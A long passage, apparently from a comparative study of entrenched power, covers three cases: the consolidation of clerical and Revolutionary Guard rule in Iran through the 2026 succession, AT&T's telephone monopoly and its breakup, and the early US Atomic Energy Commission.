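Iran had two governments in 1979. Bazargan, whom Khomeini had appointed prime minister, ran the ministries, but major decisions needed the approval of the Revolutionary Council. Khomeini had also chosen the council's members, and his clerical followers were its strongest group. Local revolutionary committees made arrests and revolutionary courts ordered executions without taking instructions from Bazargan, who complained that others held the real power.

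The government's draft constitution, published in June, provided for a strong president and no supreme clerical office. Khomeini was ready to put it to the voters with small changes, but liberals and leftists insisted that an elected assembly debate it first. This was a serious mistake, because Khomeini's Islamic Republican Party and its allies won at least 55 of the 73 seats in the August election, in which turnout was only about 52 per cent. Unlike Lenin, who had closed a Constituent Assembly that his opponents controlled, Khomeini's followers had a majority and used it to rewrite the draft. The new text placed a supreme jurist, a senior scholar of Islamic law usually called the Supreme Leader, above the president and gave him command of the armed forces. In December 99.5 per cent of voters approved it, but about 4.5 million fewer people voted than in March.

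Students stormed the American embassy on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage, a few days after Bazargan met the American national security adviser in Algiers. Khomeini endorsed the students. Bazargan could neither free the hostages nor defend his contacts with Washington, and he resigned within two days. The Revolutionary Council took over his government. The students published selected embassy papers to discredit other moderates who had spoken to American diplomats.

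Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, an economist who had been close to Khomeini in exile, won the first presidential election in January 1980 with about ten million votes, roughly three-quarters of the total. He had no party of his own. The Islamic Republican Party won control of parliament that spring and forced a prime minister on him. After Iraq invaded in September, Bani-Sadr tried to build support in the regular army, which the clergy distrusted. In June 1981 Khomeini took away his military command, and parliament declared him incompetent by 177 votes to 1. Despite his electoral support, Bani-Sadr had no means of resisting, and he went into hiding and then fled to France.

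The Mojahedin called their supporters onto the streets on 20 June 1981, and the security forces fired on them. A bomb eight days later killed the head of the Islamic Republican Party and more than seventy others, and another in August killed the new president and prime minister. In *A History of Modern Iran* (2008), the historian Ervand Abrahamian counts 497 executions of political opponents in the 28 months before June 1981 and more than 8,000 in the four years after it. The government arrested Tudeh's leaders and banned the party in 1983, although it had supported Khomeini throughout.

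The last mass killing of the decade took place in the prisons. In the summer of 1988, as the war with Iraq was ending and a Mojahedin force attacked from Iraqi territory, Khomeini ordered the execution of imprisoned Mojahedin who remained loyal to the group. Small panels briefly questioned the prisoners, many of whom were already serving sentences, and later ordered the execution of leftists as well. The lowest estimates of the death toll are around 2,800, and Amnesty International estimates about 5,000. Ayatollah Hossein Ali Montazeri, Khomeini's chosen successor, protested and lost that position within months.

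It is still unclear whether Khomeini planned all this. He had called for government by jurists in lectures in 1970, so his partners had some warning. Yet he accepted a draft constitution without a supreme jurist and at first kept clerics from standing for president, which suggests that he expected to rule through influence alone. The embassy crisis, the war and the Mojahedin's bombs then gave his followers a motive and an excuse to take every important office.

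### The Guards, the Guardian Council and the foundations

Khomeini founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in May 1979 because he did not trust the army he had inherited from the Shah. His distrust was reasonable, since the authorities uncovered a coup plot among military officers the following year. Kwame Nkrumah had faced the same problem in Ghana and never solved it. Khomeini kept the old army and built the Guards into a second one, which later acquired its own navy, missile force and intelligence service. The Guards also took charge of the Basij, a volunteer militia that recruits through mosques. The Guards began as an ill-trained militia but had grown to several hundred thousand by the end of the war with Iraq.

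The Guards then went into business under President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who let them use their engineering units for reconstruction. Their construction company, Khatam al-Anbiya, later won contracts for dams, pipelines and gas fields. In 2009 a consortium linked to the Guards bought just over half of the national telephone company for about $7.8 billion. Sanctions drove out foreign competitors and raised the profits from smuggling, so measures meant to weaken the Iranian state probably strengthened the Guards within it. Estimates of the Guards' share of the economy vary too widely to be useful, but their own income makes them less dependent on the government's budget, and therefore on elected politicians.

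The Guardian Council controls who can run for president. The Supreme Leader appoints six of its twelve members, all clerics. The head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints, nominates the other six, all lawyers, for parliament to approve. For the 2021 presidential election, 592 people registered and the council approved seven. It rejected Ali Larijani, speaker of parliament for twelve years. Ebrahim Raisi, then head of the judiciary, won easily. The council also vets candidates for the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the Leader. As Mediafax's *Cine este Mojtaba Khamenei, fiul lui Ali Khamenei și noul lider suprem* points out, the Leader directly or indirectly appoints the council's members, so he influences who may choose his successor.

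Approved candidates do compete. Mohammad Khatami, a reformist cleric, beat the establishment's favourite in 1997, and Masoud Pezeshkian won with reformist support in 2024. Neither gained control of the Guards, the courts or state television.

Large foundations give many people a material reason to support the system. After the revolution, the authorities confiscated the property of the Shah's family and of rich Iranians who had fled, and gave much of it to foundations that answer to the Leader. The Foundation of the Oppressed owns factories, farms and hotels. Others pay pensions and allowances to the poor and to the families of soldiers killed in war. This is partly ordinary welfare and partly a reward for loyalty. The link between welfare and politics can be very direct. *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters* (De Ruiter, 2026) reports that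 the foundation serving families of the war dead was one of two bodies that announced the death toll from that January's protests.

### Welfare without freedom

Khomeini told interviewers in 1978 that even Marxists would be free to express their views. In March 1979 he promised housing, and free water, electricity and buses for those in need.

The government did most for the villages. An organisation called the Construction Jihad sent young volunteers to build roads and supply water and power. From the mid-1980s, small rural clinics with locally recruited staff provided vaccinations and care for mothers. Literacy among people aged six and over rose from under half in the 1976 census to almost 88 per cent in 2016, and infant mortality fell by more than four-fifths. Some of this progress would have happened under any government, because literacy was already rising under the Shah, and other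 oil producers in the region made similar gains. But the Shah had neglected the countryside, and the revolution probably brought services there sooner. In *A Social Revolution* (2017), the sociologist Kevan Harris argues that the same programmes produced an educated population who expected more than the state then gave them.

Newspapers and political parties, unlike clinics, could endanger clerical control. In August 1979 the authorities closed Ayandegan, a newspaper that had printed Osia's criticism of the referendum. Over the next four years, liberals and leftists lost the freedom to organise.

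The economic record is poor. Inflation has averaged around 20 per cent a year since the revolution and passed 40 per cent in several recent years. Sanctions explain part of this, although Iran's leaders chose the nuclear and regional policies that provoked them. The United Nations reimposed its sanctions in September 2025. Global Sanctions' *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing* (2026) reports that, before the 2026 war began, the World Bank was forecasting a 2.3 per cent contraction for that year. Eurasia Review's *Iran Escalates Abroad As Economic Strains Deepen At Home* (2026) cites a Labour Ministry figure that 95 per cent of workers are on short-term contracts.

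### Turnout as a measure of approval

| Vote | Official turnout |
|---|---|
| Referendum on an Islamic republic, March 1979 | about 90% |
| President, 1980 | 67% |
| Referendum on constitutional changes, 1989 | 54% |
| President, 1993 | 51% |
| President, 1997 | 80% |
| President, 2009 | 85% |
| President, 2017 | 73% |
| President, 2021 | 49% |
| President, first round, 2024 | 40% |

These figures need care because, according to the Iran Data Portal, the Interior Ministry is the only official source of results and Iran does not accept international monitors. Turnout has risen and fallen rather than declined steadily. It was almost as low in 1993 as in 2021, and was highest for a presidential election in 2009, just before huge crowds accused the government of falsifying the count. People tend to vote when the Guardian Council approves a candidate who offers a real alternative. The first round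 of 2024 is therefore more telling than 2021, because three-fifths of voters stayed at home even with such a candidate, Pezeshkian, on the ballot. Turnout rose to about half in the run-off.

Surveys are more direct but have their own problems. For its *Survey Report on “The Islamic Republic”* (2019), the research group GAMAAN asked Iranians online how they would vote if the government repeated the 1979 referendum. More than 204,000 people answered, about 180,000 of them from inside Iran. In a similar survey in December 2022, 81 per cent of respondents inside the country said no to an Islamic Republic. People who choose to answer such a survey are probably more hostile to the government than average, and weighting by age or education cannot fully correct for that. Still, a sample would have to be extraordinarily skewed to hide a majority like the one in 1979. Iran International, an opposition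 broadcaster, reports that fewer than a tenth of living Iranians were adults when that vote was held.

### The protests of 2009 and 2022

The crisis of 2009 began with a presidential election between candidates the regime had approved. Officials declared that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won re-election with 63 per cent of the vote. Supporters of Mir-Hossein Mousavi, who had been prime minister during the war with Iraq, believed the count was false, and hundreds of thousands of them marched in Tehran. The Guards and the Basij suppressed the protests over several months and killed dozens of people. Mousavi had a national following and long experience of government, and he was the nearest thing to a rival the regime had faced since 1981. No part of the security forces joined him, and the authorities have kept him under house arrest since 2011.

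The protests of 2022 had no leader. They started when Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in custody after her arrest for allegedly breaking the dress code. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Two Years after Mahsa Amini* reports at least 551 deaths, thousands of arrests and ten executions by 2024. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) repeats the mission's earlier finding that the state committed crimes against humanity in suppressing the protests. The movement was hard to stop quickly because it had no leaders to arrest, but it also had nobody who could organise a long national strike or promise officers that they would be safe if they changed sides.

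Women did gain from looser enforcement of the headscarf rules. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* reports that by late 2026 even some officials' daughters went out with their hair uncovered. Like Lenin's decision to let peasants sell their grain, this eased a grievance without helping the opposition organise, and the authorities can reverse it.

### War and succession, 2025–2026

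The United States and Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 December protests over the economy broke out in Tehran's bazaar, whose merchants had helped pay for the revolution. The protests spread to all 31 provinces and around 190 cities, according to Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Norway. President Pezeshkian at first called for dialogue. On the evening of 8 January 2026 the government cut internet and telephone service, and killings rose sharply soon afterwards. Witnesses told the UN mission that security forces fired into crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns.

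Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. The government announced 3,117, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called rioters. The UN mission cites a human rights organisation's estimate of more than 7,000. The British government's *Country bulletin Iran* reports a late-January count of 6,221 confirmed deaths, with another 17,091 under investigation. By any of these figures, the crackdown was far deadlier than that of 2022. Yet the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) records that the security forces remained loyal.

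On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger attack, which killed Ali Khamenei, Supreme Leader since 1989. The Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba on 8 March. GDN Online's *Iran's new leader was lightly wounded in attacks*, citing Reuters, reports that the Guards forced the choice through because they expected him to be more pliant than his father. Vatanka (2026), in *Iran, Mojtaba and the future of the Islamic Republic*, notes that supreme authority in the Islamic Republic had never before passed from father to son, which is awkward for a state that began by abolishing a monarchy. The rules had been changed to suit a successor before, when the constitutional revision of 1989 dropped the requirement that the Leader hold the highest clerical rank, which Ali Khamenei lacked (Phenomenal World, 2026).

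The war ended most of the protests. A ceasefire lasted from April until July, when fighting resumed and an American naval blockade followed. Hindustan Times reports that the economy was 10 per cent smaller in the second quarter than a year earlier, and that oil exports in September were about a sixth of their pre-war level. Basij members hold rallies every night in city squares where protesters might gather, and have handed out rifles to loyalists. The authorities have executed nearly 700 people during the year. *Protesters rally in southwestern Iran after 13 refinery workers killed* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that the UN's special rapporteur on Iran links at least 39 executions to the January protests.

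Open opposition returned on a small scale in November. Hundreds of people demonstrated in Abdanan, a largely Kurdish town, after a road crash killed 13 refinery employees. Lorry drivers also went on strike over freight rates, and their union said the strike had reached 20 cities by its sixth day (The National, *Twenty cities, one voice*, 2026). Drivers matter more than usual while the ports are under blockade. The strikers of 1978 hurt the Shah by cutting off his oil income, but the present government has already lost most of its oil exports and continued to function.

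It is unclear who governs Iran at the end of 2026. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since taking office, although written messages come out in his name. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) reports that President Pezeshkian called communication with Khamenei very difficult in early August, but in September described meeting him for more than seven hours.

According to Hindustan Times, six men make the main decisions together. Two are civilians, Pezeshkian and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. The others are Ahmad Vahidi, who commands the Guards; Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who is secretary of the Supreme National Security Council; Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, the speaker of parliament and a former Guards general; and Ali Abdollahi, the armed forces' chief of staff. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026) reports a different list by Reinhard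 Schulze, a scholar of Islam. Schulze includes the same four military figures but replaces the two civilians with the head of the judiciary and Hossein Taeb, the cleric who runs the Basij. He stresses that he is describing informal influence and cannot show that an official committee exists.

Khamenei may still have some power of his own. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026) says that President Pezeshkian persuaded him to approve a memorandum with the United States in June. The memorandum later failed, which weakened Pezeshkian's side against Vahidi's.

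### Does Iran support the durability claim?

The Islamic Republic's survival since Levitsky and Way's book appeared in 2022 is, by itself, only weak evidence for their theory. At the yearly risks implied by their survival figures, a revolutionary regime has a 96 per cent chance of lasting another four years, and any other autocracy still has an 80 per cent chance.

The severity of the tests matters more. Within eight weeks Iran had some of its largest protests since 1979 and lost its Leader to a foreign attack. No military unit is known to have changed sides, and the leadership agreed on a successor in eight days, which is the cohesion that Levitsky and Way describe. The attack probably helped the leadership by rallying patriotic feeling and emptying the streets, as their theory predicts of outside threats. Nobody can tell whether the protests would have revived without the war.

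January's events fit less well with another of their ideas, that the willingness to fire on crowds fades with the founding generation. Iran's forces did so on a huge scale 47 years after the revolution, but part of that generation is still in command. Rezaei took charge of the Guards at 27, during the war with Iraq, and Vahidi was his deputy. A harder test will come when officers with no memory of that war have to order their forces to fire.

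Levitsky and Way measure how long regimes survive, and the Islamic Republic has survived since 1979. But the clergy who defeated Bazargan and Bani-Sadr have lost much of their power to the Revolutionary Guards, the force they created to protect themselves. Milan Svolik describes this danger in his work on dictators and their soldiers. The Guards' officers gained this power without a coup or an election. They still issue decisions in the Supreme Leader's name, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much control has already passed to them.

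## The Bell telephone monopoly, 1907–1984

The Bell System's parent, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), controlled local telephone companies across the United States, the long-distance lines that joined them, and Western Electric, which made the equipment. AT&T's senior managers are the small group here, because the company had so many small shareholders that none could easily overrule them. Unlike Lenin's party or Iran's clergy, the managers had no soldiers and relied on legislatures, regulators and courts, which protected their monopoly in return for a promise of better service. The monopoly ended when enough of those officials withdrew their support.

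### Rival networks in 1907

Bell had the telephone business almost to itself until its basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered, many of them in small towns that Bell had ignored. By 1907 they had 49 per cent of the country's telephones, according to the communications scholar Milton Mueller (1994), in *Universal Service in Telephone History*. More than half of the cities with over 5,000 people had competing exchanges (the switching offices that connected local calls), and customers of one company could not call customers of the other. In Kansas City, the main independent had about 20,000 of the 40,000 subscribers, so either company's customers could reach only about half of the city's telephones unless they paid for both services.

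Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907 and gave it the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) examines his annual reports, in which he argued that a telephone becomes more useful as it reaches more people, and that competing exchanges therefore gave each customer only part of the service. Vail wanted one company to plan and control a single network, and he accepted that public commissions would have to regulate its prices once competition had gone. He used "universal service" to mean that anyone with a telephone could call anyone else who had one, not that every home would have a telephone.

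Vail made a strong case for connecting everyone, but this did not require one company to own the whole network. Rival companies could have exchanged calls, as telephone companies do now. Vail objected that small competitors would then profit from a network that Bell had paid to build. Many independents also opposed connecting with Bell, because their exclusive hold on small towns was their best advantage over it. In Los Angeles, a report on the two local systems suggested that fully linking them would be too expensive.

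### The bargain, 1908–1934

Bell first used connection to divide the independents. It offered to connect independents in places it did not serve to its network, provided they refused to connect with its direct competitors. It began this policy in 1901, and Vail pursued it much more vigorously from 1908. Bell gained customers in the countryside without building lines there, and the remaining independents lost partners for their own long-distance networks.

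Bell also bought competitors, and in 1909 it acquired roughly 30 per cent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. By the end of 1913 AT&T faced a federal antitrust suit in the Pacific Northwest, and the postmaster general was helping to draft a bill to nationalise long-distance lines. In a letter to the attorney general on 19 December, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury offered to sell the company's Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies and open its long-distance lines to independents. President Woodrow Wilson called the offer, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment, "very gratifying" in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913).

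AT&T did sell the Western Union shares, but its offer of long-distance connections had little effect. The offer applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and about 95 per cent of calls went shorter distances. An independent company had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents extra for each call. Its customers could call Bell subscribers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

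The ban on acquisitions mattered more, until officials relaxed it. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reports that the attorney general's 1914 interpretation allowed competing local exchanges to merge. From 1917 AT&T could buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. Each city then had one telephone company, and Bell's national share stayed about the same.

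Many customers supported these mergers. In Buffalo, New York, the independent company installed automatic switching and advertised its lower rates, but people kept moving to Bell, which had nearly three times as many subscribers. The same independent was gaining customers in nearby Jamestown, where it had the larger network. Network size evidently mattered more to customers than the quality of the company. In 1917, 63 per cent of Kentucky's voters approved a constitutional amendment that allowed competing telephone companies to merge.

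That vote was a genuine mandate, but Bell had helped to limit the choice. In 1912 the head of its Kentucky subsidiary predicted that both companies would have to keep operating until people tired of having two systems and agreed to a merger at "fair rates", by which he meant higher ones. Bell was also refusing to connect its network with large competitors, so voters who wanted to call everyone in town had to either pay for two telephones or accept a monopoly.

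The Post Office ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918, which increased the pressure on companies to merge. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal regulator, exempt telephone mergers from the antitrust laws. The last competing exchanges closed by the mid-1920s. Bell had most of the country's telephones, and independent companies served the remaining areas as small monopolies.

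State commissions prevented new competitors from replacing the old ones. In 1912 Ohio's commission refused to let a second company serve the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower rates and had the village government's support. Commissions also set local rates, which were supposed to cover a company's costs plus a reasonable return on the book value of its equipment. Rate regulation gave customers some protection, but the commissions had to rely on the company's accounts. In the 1920s AT&T wanted to charge the full cost of local lines to local service, even though long-distance calls also used those lines. States regulated local rates closely, but federal regulators barely supervised long-distance rates, so AT&T could have kept the extra profit from long-distance calls. The Supreme Court rejected this accounting method in 1930.

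Congress investigated the industry before passing the Communications Act of 1934. A lawyer for a House committee called AT&T "more powerful and skilled than any State government" it dealt with. The act created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which persuaded AT&T to cut long-distance rates several times over the next decade. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the FCC did not run the industry it regulated. But the act left the monopoly intact and did not mention universal service.

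Accounts differ on how important the Kingsbury Commitment was to this outcome. Remarks the FCC published for the commitment's centenary called it a milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market. Mueller considers it only a short pause on the way to monopoly. His account is more convincing, because the decisive steps came later and needed the consent of attorneys general, state commissions and Congress. Still, the commitment ended the antitrust threat with little sacrifice by AT&T, which gave the company time to seek that consent.

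### Keeping rivals out

AT&T's rules, which regulators approved, forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its telephones or lines. AT&T said that faulty devices could damage the network or endanger its staff. Badly designed electrical equipment did pose a real risk, but the company also applied the ban to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear a call. At most, the cup made the user's voice quieter and somewhat distorted for the person at the other end. The FCC upheld the ban, but a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, overturned that decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956) because the cup helped the person using it and did no harm to the public.

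In 1968 the FCC went further in a case about the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so that, for example, a rancher far from the nearest telephone could join a call. The FCC struck down AT&T's general ban on attaching other firms' devices and allowed the company to restrict only those that harmed the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective connector from it before attaching other firms' equipment, which made that equipment more expensive. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with a system for certifying equipment as safe.

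Western Electric was a more powerful barrier because the local Bell companies, by far the largest buyers of telephone equipment, bought most of their equipment from it. An outside manufacturer with a better switch therefore had few potential customers. The arrangement also made regulation harder. AT&T controlled both the buyer and the seller, and the price Western Electric charged was passed on to telephone users, so regulators had to judge whether that price was too high.

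The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order they both agreed to. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most unregulated businesses, including computers. It also had to license its existing patents to other companies, in most cases for free. Those patents covered the transistor and other inventions from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.

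In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) tested whether free access to Bell's patents led to more innovation. They matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and compared how much later innovation built on each group. The matched patents indicated what would probably have happened to Bell's without the decree. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 2017 version, they measured later innovation by citations in new patents, which usually cite the earlier inventions they build on.

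Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A likely explanation is that makers of other electronic goods could sell whatever they developed from Bell's inventions, whereas makers of telephone equipment still had to sell to companies that belonged to Bell. Access to the patents may not explain the whole increase, because the decree also kept AT&T out of many other markets, which may have encouraged companies there to invest. Citations also miss unpatented inventions. Still, the difference between the two sectors suggests that sharing a monopoly's technology does little for its direct rivals while the monopoly still controls access to customers.

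### Did Bell deliver universal service?

Vail's promise of a fully connected network came true within the United States. Keeping that promise never threatened AT&T's control, because the company wanted to own a single connected network. Universal service later came to mean a telephone in nearly every home. The FCC's *Subscribership and Penetration* treats the number and share of households with a telephone as the most basic measure of universal service. Progress by that measure was slow and uneven.

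| Year | Households with a telephone | Farms with a telephone |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 30–35% | 39% |
| 1930 | 41% | 34% |
| 1940 | 37% | 25% |
| 1950 | 62% | 38% |
| 1960 | about 80% | 65% (1959) |
| 1970 | 85–92% | no figure |
| 1980 | 93% | no figure |

The farm figures come from USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*. The household figures combine federal statistics with Mueller's estimates, which used different methods, so small differences between decades mean little. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003) shows a fall from 98 per cent in 1979 to 93 per cent in 1980, almost certainly because the method changed. For a similar reason, Mueller lowers the FCC's 1970 figure from 92 to 85 per cent. National averages also hide large regional gaps. The Census Bureau reports that 55 per cent of homes in Mississippi had no telephone in 1960.

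Mueller argues that competition did much to spread the telephone before Bell's second monopoly. In 1895, after 18 years without serious competitors, Bell had about 252,000 telephones, or one for every 276 Americans. Nine-tenths of the telephones belonged to businesses. By 1907 independent companies had opened about 10,000 exchanges, roughly ten times as many as Bell had built during its first monopoly. By 1920 there was one telephone for every eight Americans, and homes had more telephones than businesses did.

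According to Mueller, this happened because the networks were not connected. The first company to reach a village gained customers whom its competitor's subscribers could not call, and this made its network more valuable to subscribers everywhere. Bell and the independents therefore hurried into small towns, kept prices low and courted farmers. In 1909 a Bell representative in the south-west admitted that for ten years his company had built exchanges and lines only to make its service more valuable than its competitor's. If the networks had exchanged calls, new companies could have concentrated on undercutting Bell in the cities.

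The effect of unconnected networks is hard to separate from that of competition in general, or from that of falling equipment prices. Mueller compared farm telephone ownership across states in 1920 and found that differences in average farm value accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation, and differences in the independents' share of telephones for about 13 per cent. Independents may also have chosen states where farmers could already afford a telephone. But Bell had years to serve small towns before 1894 and mostly did not, which is good evidence that competition mattered.

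The monopoly did not protect rural service afterwards. The share of farms with a telephone fell by more than a third between 1920 and 1940 and did not return to its 1920 level until about 1950. Farm incomes were low in the 1920s and fell further in the Depression, so the monopoly was not the only cause and perhaps not the main one. Independent companies also owned many of the rural lines. After 1949, federal loans to rural telephone companies helped rebuild service.

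AT&T's defenders later credited the regulated monopoly with making telephones affordable, because long-distance callers subsidised local service. Those subsidies were small until the mid-1960s, and Mueller estimates that 78 per cent of households already had a telephone by then. The average monthly charge for home service, in 1980 dollars, fell from $14.70 in 1965 to $8.60 in 1980. Cheaper service may have helped some of the remaining households get a telephone, but rising incomes probably explain more of the growth in telephone ownership since 1945. Mueller points out that local rates doubled after 1982 with hardly any effect on the number of homes with telephones.

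### Why the monopoly ended

Microwave radio, which developed quickly during the Second World War, made it much cheaper to compete with AT&T in long distance, because towers a few dozen miles apart could relay calls between cities without a continuous cable. In 1959 the FCC allowed large companies to build microwave systems for their own use. In 1963 a small company that became MCI asked to build a link between Chicago and St Louis and sell private lines to businesses. AT&T opposed the plan, but the FCC approved it in 1969 by four votes to three.

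AT&T's prices had made busy long-distance routes attractive to competitors. AT&T charged the same for calls of equal distance on busy and quiet routes, although calls on busy routes cost much less to carry. The growing subsidy for local service also raised long-distance rates. MCI could undercut AT&T on the busiest routes because its prices didn't have to cover quiet routes or the local subsidy.

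But MCI still needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. AT&T delayed some connections and refused others, and MCI sued in 1974. The next year MCI began selling Execunet, which let customers dial into its network from an ordinary telephone and call other cities. The FCC had meant to allow competition only in private lines, so it ordered MCI to stop. In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had never properly decided that AT&T should have a monopoly on ordinary long-distance calls. Regulators had changed their minds about competition only gradually, and the courts allowed more of it than the regulators had intended.

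AT&T turned to Congress for help. In a 1975 report for the company, the lawyer Eugene Rostow claimed that the Communications Act of 1934 had given a regulated monopoly the task of providing universal service. Mueller traces the modern history of the term to this report, in which Rostow attributed to Congress a goal that the act never stated. The Bell bill, which would have restored AT&T's protection, attracted many sponsors in 1976 but did not pass. Vail had used universal service to win approval for a monopoly, and his successors gave the phrase a new meaning to defend it. By then, however, they faced organised competitors and large business customers who wanted cheaper calls.

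The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, accusing it of illegally obstructing competitors in long distance and equipment, and asked the court to break up the company. The trial began in 1981 before Judge Harold Greene. That September he refused to dismiss the case, saying that the government's evidence showed repeated violations over many years. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the government to drop the suit, arguing that national security depended on a unified network. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, continued with it.

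AT&T settled in January 1982, and Greene approved the new decree that August after requiring some changes. The decree made AT&T give up its local telephone companies but let it keep its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and enter the computer industry. AT&T had good reason to settle because its leaders expected to lose the case and a jury had already awarded MCI damages that the law tripled to $1.8 billion. Later proceedings greatly reduced that sum.

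The government sued AT&T under the same antitrust law in 1949 but settled without breaking up the company. By 1981, competitors could testify about what AT&T had done to them, and a working rival long-distance service was evidence that customers had an alternative. Microwave radio made that service possible, but AT&T could still have cut it off from local customers if regulators and courts had allowed it.

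The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984 and created seven regional companies. Callers could soon choose between long-distance companies, but most still had only one local company. One of the seven, Southwestern Bell, later renamed itself SBC, bought two of the others, and in 2005 bought AT&T and took its name. By then it had to compete with mobile and cable companies, so reuniting much of the old Bell System did not restore the monopoly.

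## The United States Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, both military and commercial, from January 1947 to January 1975. Congress created it a year after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and put five commissioners in charge of the bomb factories, laboratories, uranium and classified information. They answered mainly to an 18-member committee of Congress, so about two dozen people made most of the decisions about nuclear technology. The AEC got its monopoly by law and later became the regulator as well, whereas Bell's managers had to bargain with regulators for their monopoly.

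### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The War Department drafted the first major bill on atomic energy in 1945, and many atomic scientists feared that it would leave the army in charge. Their protests led the Senate to start again under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). The compromise created a civilian commission but let a committee of military officers appeal its decisions to the president through the service secretaries. President Harry Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946. Some of the act's keenest supporters were conservatives who had opposed big government all their careers but accepted a state monopoly to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union.

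The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of nearly every plant that could produce them. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making atomic weapons or their ingredients. All information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power was "restricted data" unless the commission decided that publishing it was safe, so a scientist's new idea could be secret before any official had seen it. Anyone who shared such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. After the FBI had investigated each person, the commission decided who could have access to the data.

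The president kept some power over the commission. He chose its members, subject to Senate approval, and the commission needed his authorisation at least once a year to produce bombs. But he could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In return, Congress promised in the act to use atomic energy to improve public welfare, raise living standards and strengthen free competition, so far as national defence allowed. Congress also acknowledged that nobody could yet foresee the technology's effects and that the law would need revision, so it meant to keep the power to withdraw this mandate.

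### An overseer that became a partner

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, was supposed to oversee the commission on behalf of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. The House and Senate normally draft separate bills and appoint negotiators to settle the differences. The joint committee sent both houses the same bill, and if the two chambers still disagreed, its members did the negotiating.

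The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also had information that other members of Congress could not get. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the country had, and where they were, only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. Few members outside the committee knew enough to challenge its proposals.

The joint committee was fairly passive until 1949, then began pressing the AEC to expand. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting on them, which gave members a chance to block them. In 1960 one member, Craig Hosmer, complained that nobody clearly understood which policies the committee should decide and which the commission should. The Congressional Research Service notes that members shared a strong commitment to nuclear power. This made the committee a poor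 check on the programme, because the people best placed to tell Congress that something had gone wrong were among the programme's main promoters.

The AEC and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy quarrelled. Lewis Strauss, a financier and retired admiral who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, withheld information from the committee and feuded with Senator Clinton Anderson, one of its chairmen. The committee approved Strauss's successor only after he assured it that he shared its view of how to run the agency. The two sides disagreed over who should lead the programme and how fast it should grow, but neither wanted to hand control to anyone else.

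### Admitting private companies

By 1954, British and Soviet work on civilian reactors had persuaded American leaders to let private companies into nuclear power. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, recount more than six months of argument, including one of the longest filibusters in Senate history. Democrats feared that the government would give away technology that taxpayers had paid for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel.

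The AEC now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that a single agency could not do all three properly, and that the priority the AEC gave to weapons and promotion gradually eroded the public's trust in its safety work. The 1954 act had also given the commission new essential supporters, the electricity companies. The AEC could build bombs with money from Congress, but commercial nuclear power needed these companies to invest, and they could refuse. The AEC offered them free research, subsidies and free use of its fuel for seven years. It also worried about frightening them away, and in 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" could destroy the industry before it got started.

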